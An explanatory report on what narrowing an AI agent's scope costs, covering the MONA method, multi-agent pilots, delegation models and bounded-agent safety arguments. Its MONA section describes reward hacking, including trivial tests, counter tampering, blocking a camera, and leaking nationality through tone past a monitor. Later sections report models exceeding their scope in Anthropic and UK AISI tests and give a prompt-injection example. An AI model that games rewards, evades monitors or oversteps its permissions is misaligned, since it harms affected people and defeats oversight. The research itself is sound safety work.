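*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that keeps the short horizon but still rewards actions with worthwhile later benefits. At each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives this score without seeing the results, and training never credits an action with rewards from later steps.

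In the example with the machine, an overseer who expects the tool to add 10 on each of three days would give an approval score of 30. Installing the tool then scores 25, so the agent prefers it to ordinary work. If the overseer expects a total gain of less than 15, the agent does not install the tool.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer doesn't want. For example, the agent could spend the first day altering the counter that records the machine's output. Ordinary reinforcement learning would encourage this because the later readings would be high. With MONA, those readings don't count towards the first day's reward, and the overseer has no reason to think that altering the counter is useful work.

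Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for valid, correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor programs could pass. With MONA, it received less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

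In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances less favourably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, so the accuracy it lost came from using information the designers wanted it to ignore.

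In the last experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when a box went in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA and accurate approval, it pushed in one, as intended. With less accurate approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task reliably.

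The method stops working if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

### What MONA gives up

These experiments do not measure the loss of good strategies that an overseer would fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wrote that "there may be a performance cost to using MONA" and that it will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example was a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. They advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks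 they considered limited.

The MONA paper also proves that the loss can be zero. If approval correctly reflects the value of continuing with the best possible plan, MONA finds an optimal plan. If approval reflects how well a particular expert would do from then on, the agent earns at least as much reward as that expert. A longer horizon is also not always better. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a path that looks better over those two steps and ends up with −91.

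A later test suggests that good approval is hard to produce. In the original grid experiment's published data for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval produced no reward hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with scores from a model trained on examples. The best version still showed no reward hacking, but the agent did what was intended in only 11.9% of episodes, and an agent that hardly ever completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Much of the drop may come from short training, since Heath used at most 3,072 training steps and the original study used about a million.

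Rewarding an agent for single decisions can reduce long-run value when the reward doesn't include an overseer's judgment of each decision's later effects. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained a model to restock onions in a simulated wholesale business, scoring each morning's decision separately. The morning scores rose, but the value of the business over 90 days fell. The scores encouraged large orders of a single product and left out the effects on spoilage, shared deliveries and the cash available for other stock.

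Rewarding only the final result also has a drawback, because the agent must work out which of its many actions mattered. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained this way completed 76.7% of short household tasks but only 53.5% of long ones. Longer tasks are harder under any method, but adding rewards for intermediate milestones improved results, and the relative gains were larger on longer tasks. As with the local rewards discussed earlier, more immediate feedback can reduce execution loss.

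How much performance an agent loses under a short horizon also depends on how well it would have used a long one. Bansal and colleagues had 16 leading models run the simulated business for 90 days and judged them only on the business's final value. A simple fixed buying rule earned an average of $6,412, and only three models did better. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, while a program that followed expert practices earned $10,795. In some of the simulations, customers ordered less after receiving incomplete deliveries. The researchers closely examined nine models in these runs. The models noted the connection in 21% of the runs but acted on it promptly for every customer in only 4%. Agents that plan this poorly lose less from a short horizon, but the loss will grow as their planning improves.

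## Can the cost be estimated before the scope is fixed?

A designer usually has to set an agent's scope before seeing how well it works. In a problem as small as the workshop's, listing every case gives the exact restriction loss, but exact planning for several agents soon becomes intractable. The table lists four rougher methods in order of how much data they need.

| Method | What it requires | What it returns | How it fails |
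|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate from the coupling | A rough measure of how strongly the agents' actions interact | An estimate of the restriction loss | One number may not describe the coupling, and real agents make errors |
| Bound the loss with a trial price | The value each agent gets from any amount of a shared resource | An upper limit on the loss | The limit can be loose, or wrong if the values are wrong |
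| Run a pilot | Sampled tasks, run with and without the limit | A measured gap with a margin of error | Small gaps and rare events escape it |
| Predict from task features | Results from many earlier tasks and systems | A ranking of designs and a rough success rate | New kinds of task or model may not follow the old pattern |

### Calculating from the coupling

In the two-agent problem, agents that see only their own conditions lose a fraction q² of the value of responding to those conditions. A designer can estimate q by changing the two actions separately and together. For example, when both conditions are 1, q is 0.5 and agent 2 does nothing, agent 1's first unit adds 1 to the joint payoff and its second unit subtracts 1, so the gain per unit drops by 2. If agent 2 has already chosen one unit, agent 1's first unit adds 0 instead of 1, a drop of 1. Dividing the second drop by the first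 gives q, which is 1/2.

A rough range for q is often enough. If q is certainly below 0.2, the loss is less than 4%, and the designer may not need a closer estimate. With stronger coupling, small errors matter, since a q between 0.4 and 0.6 means a loss between 16% and 36%. Narrowing that range by experiment can take many trials. If the joint payoff varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1, estimating q to within 0.1 takes about 1,500 trials, even when the designer already knows how fast each agent's own returns diminish.

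The method doesn't work when no single number can describe the coupling, as with two coding agents whose program fails unless they choose the same data format. It also leaves out execution loss, which is a serious omission for language models. For the Collaboration Tax puzzles, it would have estimated a loss near zero, but Sun and colleagues measured an average loss of 28%.

A designer could use test tasks with known coupling to estimate how much to add for execution loss. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) uses two kinds. In the independent kind, each agent solves one of two unrelated mathematics problems. In the dependent kind, one agent writes the reasoning for a problem and the other gives the final answer. The designer could run the intended agents on both kinds and measure how much more performance they lose on the dependent kind.

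### Bounding the loss with a trial price

Suppose a designer plans to give two agents equal quotas of 4 units of computing capacity. As before, x units are worth 10x − x² to agent 1 and 6x − x² to agent 2, so equal quotas achieve 24. The designer doesn't know the best possible total, but any trial price gives an upper limit on it. At a price of 3 per unit, the limit is the sum of three amounts:

agent 1's largest surplus: (10 − 3)² / 4 = 12.25

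agent 2's largest surplus: (6 − 3)² / 4 = 2.25

the value of the capacity at that price: 3 × 4 = 12

Equal quotas achieve 24, and no plan can achieve more than 26.5, so equal quotas lose at most 2.5. Any plan that does better than equal quotas gives a lower limit on the loss. Quotas of 2.5 and 1.5 achieve 25.5, so equal quotas lose at least 1.5. The designer therefore knows that the loss is between 1.5 and 2.5 without finding the best plan. (The best plan achieves 26, so the loss is 2.)

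A badly chosen price makes the limit looser but still valid. A price of 0 allows a loss of up to 10, and a price of 6 allows up to 4. When conditions vary, the designer can repeat the calculation for a sample of days and average the results. On the quiet days described earlier, a price of 0 gives a limit of 5, which equal quotas already achieve, so nothing is lost. If half of all days are quiet, the average loss is therefore at most 1.25.

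In the workshop example, treating the budget as free gives an upper limit on earnings of half of 1,500 plus half of 4,000, or 2,750 dollars a week. The best limited plan earns 2,000, so it loses at most 750, twice the true loss of 375. No constant price lowers the 2,750 limit, but a price of 2,000 charged only in weeks with both opportunities lowers it to 2,375, which gives the true loss. For indivisible jobs, the duality gap can keep the limit loose even at the best price.

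A more dangerous error is to underestimate what an agent could do with the resource. Suppose agent 1 is asked for its best choice at a price of 3 and mistakenly picks 2 units, for a surplus of 10 instead of 12.25. The calculated upper limit then falls to 24.25, below the true optimum, so equal quotas appear to lose at most 0.25. Language models are likely to make mistakes like this, so a designer who relies on their answers should treat the result as an estimate rather than a guarantee.

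### Running a pilot

A pilot runs the same tasks with and without a limit on information or permissions. The more tasks it includes, the smaller the gap in success rates it can detect. The table shows roughly the smallest gap that a pilot would detect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks without the limit. The middle column also assumes that the two versions get different results on 20% of tasks.

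| Tasks per version | Both versions do the same tasks | Each version does different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points | 27 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 19 points |
| 400 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 1,600 | 3 points | 5 points |

Testing both versions on the same tasks helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out. Even so, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many tasks. If a pilot of 50 tasks finds no significant difference, that does not rule out a loss that many organisations would care about.

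The designer also has to decide which limits to change together. In the workshop, the purchasing agent cannot see the order book and has savings as its target. The weekly average depends on both:

| Purchasing agent's target | Order book hidden | Order book visible |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on materials | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| The workshop's profit | 2,000 | 2,375 |

A pilot that only opened the order book would show no benefit, because an agent that pursues only savings ignores rush orders. The workshop would wrongly conclude that hiding the order book does not reduce performance. Testing all four combinations avoids this mistake.

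*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment that could serve as a template for such pilots. Yang and Shi simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Either a single agent or a team of three agents built from the same model handled each conversation. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent was the only one that could use the tools, and an adviser interpreted company policy. Both systems attempted the same 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and company.

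The resulting margins of error were between 7 and 12 points, small enough to establish losses of 11 to 81 points in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed basic technical checks. The commercial models' recorded cost was about $516 for the whole study of some 7,950 conversations, so a pilot for one decision can be cheap if the simulated customers are realistic enough. The choice of model to play the customer may affect the result. In the remaining combination, the team scored 3 points higher than the single agent with one customer model and 10 points higher with another, although the difference between those two results could be due to chance.

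Yang and Shi also tested a single agent that followed the same plan-and-review routine as the team. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team, so the routine itself did not cause the team's loss. Part of the loss may have occurred because the orchestrator could not see the definitions of the tools it told the database agent to use. Only 25% of its orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with that change.

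Differences in computation can also distort the comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single agent that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent answered several times and its most common answer was used. The paper proposes that a comparison shows narrow agents do worse only if the broad agent wins with no more computation than they use, and shows they do better only if the broad agent loses with at least as much.

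The token budget should also match what the agents will have in practice. In Yang and Shi's study, about three quarters of the team's average loss came from conversations that ran out of tokens. With no token limit, the telecom team using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the single agent's performance but typically used 5.5 times as many tokens.

Finally, a pilot needs varied tasks as well as a large number of them. Before their experiment, Yang and Shi calculated that they would probably detect a moderate relationship between a model's capability and the team's advantage. The calculation allowed for chance differences between tasks, but results across combinations of model and company had 18.6 times the expected variance, so they could not tell whether the relationship existed. An organisation that tests 400 similar tasks likewise learns little about other parts of its work.

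### Predicting from task features

If similar systems have already attempted many tasks, a designer can look for features that predict how a new division of work will perform. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from TeamBench, tried this with 260 configurations in its latest version, each combining a model, a benchmark and an architecture. One architecture was a single agent. In the other four, several agents worked independently and pooled their results, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or combined an orchestrator with direct discussion. All five architectures had the same tools and prompts and similar computing budgets.

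| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The last two columns show changes relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial questions are easy to divide because agents can study company filings, news and operations at the same time. A typical planning task is to look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item, and splitting those steps among three agents adds messages without removing any work.

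Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as message traffic. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit. Using only capability and the numbers of tools and agents gives 0.360, so the other 16 parameters add very little. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported an R² of 0.513 for an earlier version with four benchmarks. Adding two benchmarks made success harder to predict, which suggests the fit depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

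The same regression picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It can rank options correctly even when it mispredicts the size of a loss, because many errors push every prediction in the same direction. Suppose a broad agent would succeed on 60% of tasks and a narrow team on 50%, but the regression misjudges the difficulty of the tasks and predicts 45% and 42%. It still ranks the broad agent first, but it predicts a loss of 3 points instead of 10. The ranking is enough for someone who only wants the most successful system, but someone who would accept a loss of up to 5 points for the sake of safety would wrongly choose the narrow team.

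The 87% was also measured on held-out configurations from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the regression could learn, for instance, that teams do well at financial analysis. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, success rates were hard to predict. They also tried three newer models on the web research tasks. The regression predicted that the hybrid design would do best with all three, at 56% success. That design's actual success rate was between 39% and 44%, and another design did better each time.

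Task features seem to be the right basis for an estimate. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) simulated abstract problem-solving agents on 30 mathematical tasks and found that the task's qualities had 4.5 times the effect of the communication network alone. The best network also varied by task, so a rule drawn from one kind of work may not suit another.

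### What the 45% threshold does and does not show

Kim and colleagues derive a simple rule from their regression: adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and to hurt when it succeeds on more. In standardised units, the effect of adding agents is roughly

0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success)

This is zero at 0.17 standard deviations above the average, or about 45% by the paper's conversion. The crossing point is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the crossing anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number, which expresses the decline, is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the similarity between configurations on the same benchmark. The single agent's success still significantly predicts a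 team's success, but this may only show that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for several.

The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Those tests used the software repair and command-line benchmarks, which also supplied 80 of the 260 configurations behind the regression. Each success rate came from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so taking the best of several teams gives the team side an advantage from chance. If four designs each had a long-run success rate of 30% and their results were independent, the best would score about 40% on a test of 20 tasks.

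Luck can also distort the pattern, as in the TeamBench comparison, because the single agent's score is part of the gain it is supposed to predict. Yang and Shi give a formula for this effect. With 20 tasks, success rates near 50% and true differences of about 19 points between combinations, the gain appears to fall by 2.5 points for every 10-point rise in the single agent's score, even if capability makes no difference. They avoided this distortion by judging each model's capability from its scores on the other companies' tasks.

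Their experiment tested the rule again. The rule predicted a loss for the team in the ten combinations where the single agent was clearly above 45%, and the team lost in all ten. It predicted a gain in the two that were clearly below, but the team lost those too, by 13 and 22 points. Always predicting that the single agent would do better would have been correct in all twelve. The experiment covered only one team design, which had a known flaw, and only two combinations tested the prediction of a gain, but the results don't support the part of the rule that recommends dividing the work.

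*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. The threshold is a reasonable warning against expecting extra agents to improve on a strong single agent, but it doesn't show that a narrow mandate would greatly reduce performance. In software repair, where the single agent averaged 52%, the team with an orchestrator scored only 1.6 points lower.

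### What an estimate can miss

A pilot compares the narrow agents with a real broad agent, but the total loss depends on the unrestricted optimum, which may be unknown. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves how much such a comparison can establish. If the best broad agent tested succeeds on 80% of tasks and the narrow agents on 70%, the optimum could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so the loss is between 10 and 30 points, before allowing for sampling error. Testing a better broad agent can raise the 10-point minimum, and a bound from a trial price can lower the 30-point maximum.

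A pilot may underestimate the performance lost to a narrow mandate if the designer's first broad agent has a long, unsorted list of tools. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that a single agent becomes much worse at choosing the right skill once its library passes a certain size, mainly because similar skills are easy to confuse. Grouping the skills, so that the agent first chooses a category, reduced the problem.

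Rare interactions can cause most of the loss yet never appear in a pilot. If none occurs in 100 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If each one loses $1,000, that rate would mean an average loss of $30 per task. Yang and Shi hoped that a team would prevent wrongful changes to the database, but in 1,950 conversations of each kind, these occurred in only 55 with a single agent and 43 with a team, too few to show a difference. A designer can instead write tasks that contain the rare interaction, measure the loss on those, and multiply it by how often the interaction occurs in past records.

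Estimates also go out of date as models improve, because a division of work that helps one model may not help a stronger one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor that had the same tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair's success rate was 6.8 percentage points higher in ERPNext, a business system where later steps often depend on earlier records. With a stronger model, the two designs' overall success rates were within 0.1 points of each other, and the single agent was cheaper. The paper concludes that the planner mainly made up for weaknesses in the model.

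An agent's scope can change which tasks people send it. Suppose an agent gets 100 requests a week and fails on 10 of them because it lacks a permission they need. After a month, staff stop sending those 10, and the agent succeeds on the 90 that remain. Its success rate has risen from 90% to 100%, but the organisation is no better off. To measure the loss, the designer has to sample the work people need done, including requests that no longer reach the agent.

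### A worked scope decision

Suppose the workshop adds an agent to answer customers' emails and has to decide whether to let the agent read payment records. The agent will receive 2,000 emails a month, and each one it resolves saves $5 of staff time. After considering the risks, the owner decides to grant access only if doing so is worth at least $500 a month.

1. **Find an upper limit.** Past emails show that 10% of questions require payment records. If the agent resolved all of these with access and none without it, access would be worth 200 × 5 = 1,000 dollars a month. This is above 500, so the owner needs a better estimate.
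2. **Test the emails that matter.** The owner copies 100 past emails about payments into a test system and gives each one to both versions of the agent, with the same model and token budget. Only the version with access resolves 35 of them, and only the version without it resolves 5. The gap is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 11.
3. **Convert the gap into money.** A gap of 30 points on 200 emails is worth 300 dollars a month, with a range from about 190 to 410.
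4. **Check the other emails.** The owner also tests 100 emails on other subjects. The two versions perform about equally well, but a margin of error of 6 points on 1,800 emails would be worth 540 dollars, more than the whole threshold. The activity log is more informative here: the agent never opened the payment records for these emails, so access probably made little difference.
5. **Add rare cases.** Once in the past two years, a late reply to a customer who reported a fraudulent charge cost the workshop 2,400 dollars, or 100 dollars a month on average. One case is too few for a reliable rate. The owner therefore adds a rule that forwards any email about an unrecognised charge to a person at once.
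6. **Decide, and note what would reverse the decision.** The estimate stays below 500 dollars, so the agent does not get access. The answer would change if the gap grew from 30 to 50 points, or if payment questions rose from 10% to about 17% of emails. The owner keeps the test emails, reruns them whenever the model changes, and counts payment questions every month, including those that customers now send directly to staff.

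## When is a narrow mandate worth its cost?

A narrow mandate is worth having when it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs in lost performance. In the earlier example, taking away the purchasing agent's permission to cancel orders cost the workshop 100 dollars a week. Suppose someone who hijacked the agent could use that permission to do 50,000 dollars of damage. Removing it is then worthwhile if the chance of a hijacking is above 0.2% a week. If the agent can ask a person to cancel orders instead, the limit costs only 1 dollar a week and is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.002%, provided the person refuses the hijacked agent's requests.

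Only the harm that the limit removes counts in this comparison. A hijacked agent that cannot cancel orders can still place bad ones.

### How much freedom to give an agent that may aim too high

In 1977, the economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of how much freedom to give an agent. In the standard model of delegation, a principal hands a decision to an agent that knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well and can only limit the options the agent may choose from.

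Suppose the purchasing agent decides how many tonnes of steel to order each week. The right amount, t, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent can observe it. The loss is the square of the difference between the order and t. The agent aims 0.25 tonnes too high, so it orders t + 0.25 when its orders are unrestricted.

- With full freedom, every order is 0.25 too large, so the loss is 0.25², or 0.0625.
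- With no discretion, the agent always orders 0.5. The average loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12, or 0.0833.
- With a cap at 0.75, the agent still orders t + 0.25 whenever t is below 0.5. That happens half the time and adds 0.0313 to the average loss. In the other weeks it orders 0.75 while t lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The squared error in those weeks averages 0.25²/3, or 0.0208, which adds another 0.0104. The total is 0.0417.

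Moving the cap changes the order only in weeks when the cap binds, so the best cap equals the average of the right amount, t, in those weeks. A cap of 0.75 binds when t is above 0.5, and t then averages 0.75. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general form of this condition and note that a more biased agent should get a lower cap. In this example, the best cap is 1 minus the bias. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the agent should have no discretion.

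Holmström proved that no other set of permitted decisions beats a simple range, assuming an evenly spread state, squared losses and a constant bias. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which a range remains best in more general settings, and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

The designer may not know whether the agent is biased, so the table adds an unbiased agent and a looser cap of 1, the largest order the workshop ever needs.

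| Rule | Loss if the agent aims 0.25 too high | Loss if the agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Cap at 1 | 0.0521 | 0 |
| Cap at 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0052 |
| Always order 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Compared with full freedom, the cap at 0.75 improves performance by 0.0208 if the agent is biased and lowers it by 0.0052 if it isn't. The gain is four times the loss, so the cap improves performance on average when the chance of bias exceeds 20%.

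A smaller chance of bias still does not justify full freedom. The cap at 1 does not reduce an unbiased agent's performance, just as removing a permission that no task requires would not. If the chance of bias is p, the best cap is 1 − 0.25√p, which is below 1 for any p above zero. At a 20% chance of bias, the best cap is 0.89, which lowers the average loss from 0.0125 under full freedom to 0.0095. The cap at 0.75 gives the same average loss as full freedom.

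The best cap also depends on which errors do more harm. If ordering too much did four times as much harm as ordering too little by the same amount, the best cap for the biased agent would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

Ball and Gao point out that tight limits also discourage research, because an agent with little control over a decision has little to gain from investigating it. In their model, the best rule can forbid the decision the agent would make if it knew nothing, along with those close to it, which makes staying ignorant unattractive. The weaker incentive to research matters less for software that searches whenever its instructions require it, but it could affect agents that pay for their own searches out of a budget.

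### Scopes that widen on request

Sales staff can often give discounts up to a fixed percentage and must ask a supervisor for anything larger. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, added a similar option to the delegation model. The agent may choose anything up to a cap or request a check. A check has a fixed cost and reveals the agent's situation, and the agent must then make the best decision for the principal.

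In the steel example, an agent that makes a request gets t tonnes instead of the t + 0.25 it wants, so it asks only when t is above the cap. With the cap at 0.75, it asks one week in four. The average loss under the fixed cap in those weeks is 0.0208, so allowing requests is worthwhile if each check adds less than 0.0208 to the loss. This threshold is the same for an unbiased agent, which asks in the same weeks.

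Being able to check requests also makes tighter caps affordable. Suppose each check costs 0.02.

| Rule | Decisions checked | Loss, biased agent | Loss, unbiased agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 0.75, no requests | 0% | 0.0417 | 0.0052 |
| Cap at 0.75, with requests | 25% | 0.0415 | 0.0050 |
| Cap at 0.50, with requests | 50% | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| Cap at 0.14, with requests | 86% | 0.0181 | 0.0172 |

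These losses include the loss from the checks themselves. With checks adding this much loss, adding requests to the existing cap achieves almost nothing. But if the agent is biased, each unchecked order below the cap can lose up to 0.0625, three times as much as a check, so the best cap for that agent is only 0.14. With an unbiased agent, most of the checks that cap requires would be wasted.

Halac and Yared proved that a cap with requests is the best rule when the cost of checks is low enough, and that checking every decision is never best. Their result assumes perfect checks. If the reviewer simply approves every request, the biased agent always gets t + 0.25, and the loss returns to 0.0625 plus the cost of the reviews. A person who has to review 86% of an agent's decisions could easily start approving everything.

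Fixed scopes are safer when an agent would ask for a wider scope too often for anyone to examine the requests, or when the reviewer knows only what the agent reports. Scopes that widen on request work better when the agent rarely needs a wider one and someone can confirm the need independently, for example by looking up a mistaken order in the supplier's records.

A designer can also widen the scope as the agent builds a good record. As the chance that the agent is biased falls from 100% to 5%, the best fixed cap rises from 0.75 to 0.94. However, a record built under a tight cap is incomplete evidence. With a cap of 0.75, biased and unbiased agents both order exactly 0.75 whenever t is above 0.75, so the designer cannot learn from those weeks what either would do with more freedom.

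### Limits that fail to hold

So far the agent has always stayed within its cap, but real agents sometimes don't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, sometimes despite restrictions meant to prevent them. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

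In a test with more serious results, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so the agent's permissions were wider than its intended scope. They had also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

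A limit that holds only some of the time can sacrifice just as much performance for less benefit. Suppose the cap at 0.75 is only an instruction, which an unbiased agent always follows but a biased agent ignores half the time. The benefit with a biased agent drops from 0.0208 to 0.0104, so the cap is worthwhile only if the chance of bias exceeds 33%, up from 20%. If biased agents always ignored the cap, it would restrict only unbiased agents, which don't need it.

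Enforcing a limit through permissions avoids this problem as long as the enforcement works. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests either. Such measures make tests less like real use, which is itself a loss of performance. But enforcement does not have to reduce performance much. In TeamBench, replacing prompted roles with system permissions did not significantly change the share of tasks that teams completed.

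### How a narrow objective can do harm

Narrowing an agent's objective is different from narrowing its permissions, because an agent with a narrow objective may still be able to affect everything the objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several features of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so the agent eventually has to take resources from the features it ignores.

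One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each.

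| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, pursuing the narrow objective also raises the total, from 16 to 20. After that, diversity and well-being fall by more than revenue and engagement rise. The system's own score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would see no reason to stop the system.

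In this example the final loss is modest because the ignored features cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if increasing any feature eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, and the ignored features can fall low enough, the loss can be far larger. Optimising a fixed objective that omits some features, whichever ones they are, then eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start by an arbitrarily large amount. The earlier guarantees for agents with local objectives, such as achieving at least half of the best total, do not apply here because they depend on the agents' objectives together reflecting the total in a particular way.

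Real incidents can be similar. In a September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic called its models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models took these actions to solve the exercises they had been given and did not pursue other aims. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed is to forbid the agent from changing anything its objective omits. Every gain in its score is then a real gain. But in the table's example, all the resources are already in use, so an agent that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 does no harm but can't improve anything either. In practice, it is also hard to tell an agent to leave alone the many things that nobody has listed.

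The other remedy is to let a person revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers the features where improvement currently matters most. In the example, the person would keep revenue and engagement as the objective until all four features reached 5, and then stop. This works if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and doesn't sacrifice the omitted features without gaining anything in return. A narrow objective is therefore much safer for an agent that also has limited permissions and a supervisor who can interrupt it, but on its own it may be the most dangerous limit a designer can choose.

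### The case for building whole systems from bounded agents

The same choice arises on a larger scale when developers decide what kind of advanced AI to build. In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. One service might model the world while others plan or make decisions, as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) summarise the idea in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. Drexler therefore saw the main danger in large collections of services rather than in any single agent.

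Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that confining an agent's knowledge to one field reduces what it can work out, restricting its actions reduces the damage it can do, and shortening its planning horizon makes it harder for the agent to devise complex, dangerous plans. They prefer an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and suggest using it to estimate the harm from each action another agent proposes and block those that are too risky. This guardrail would adjust the agent's scope action by action, so it could permit a powerful action in harmless circumstances.

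Bengio and colleagues also question whether anyone can weigh costs against harms when the harm would be catastrophic. A break-even probability like the workshop's 0.2% is useful only if someone can judge whether the true probability is above or below it. For extremely severe harms of unknown likelihood, they appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution before the probability is known.

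The most direct defence of narrow mandates is *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026). It acknowledges that systems of deliberately limited agents get less general capability from the same amount of computation, but calls this "well worth the cost". Designers can test each agent against a narrow specification, trace a failure to one component and replace it. Designers can also divide abilities that are dangerous in combination among different agents. An office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages anywhere is a serious security risk, because a malicious page could instruct it to send the data out. That attack is harder if no single agent has all three abilities.

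Hyland and colleagues' view that narrow mandates are "well worth the cost" is a judgement, because they measure neither the lost capability nor the harm avoided. They make an exception for work that depends on keeping everything in one context, for which they recommend a single agent. The losses measured so far vary too much between tasks for any general verdict to be right for all of them. Their judgement is most plausible for systems that could do severe harm and whose work is easy to divide.

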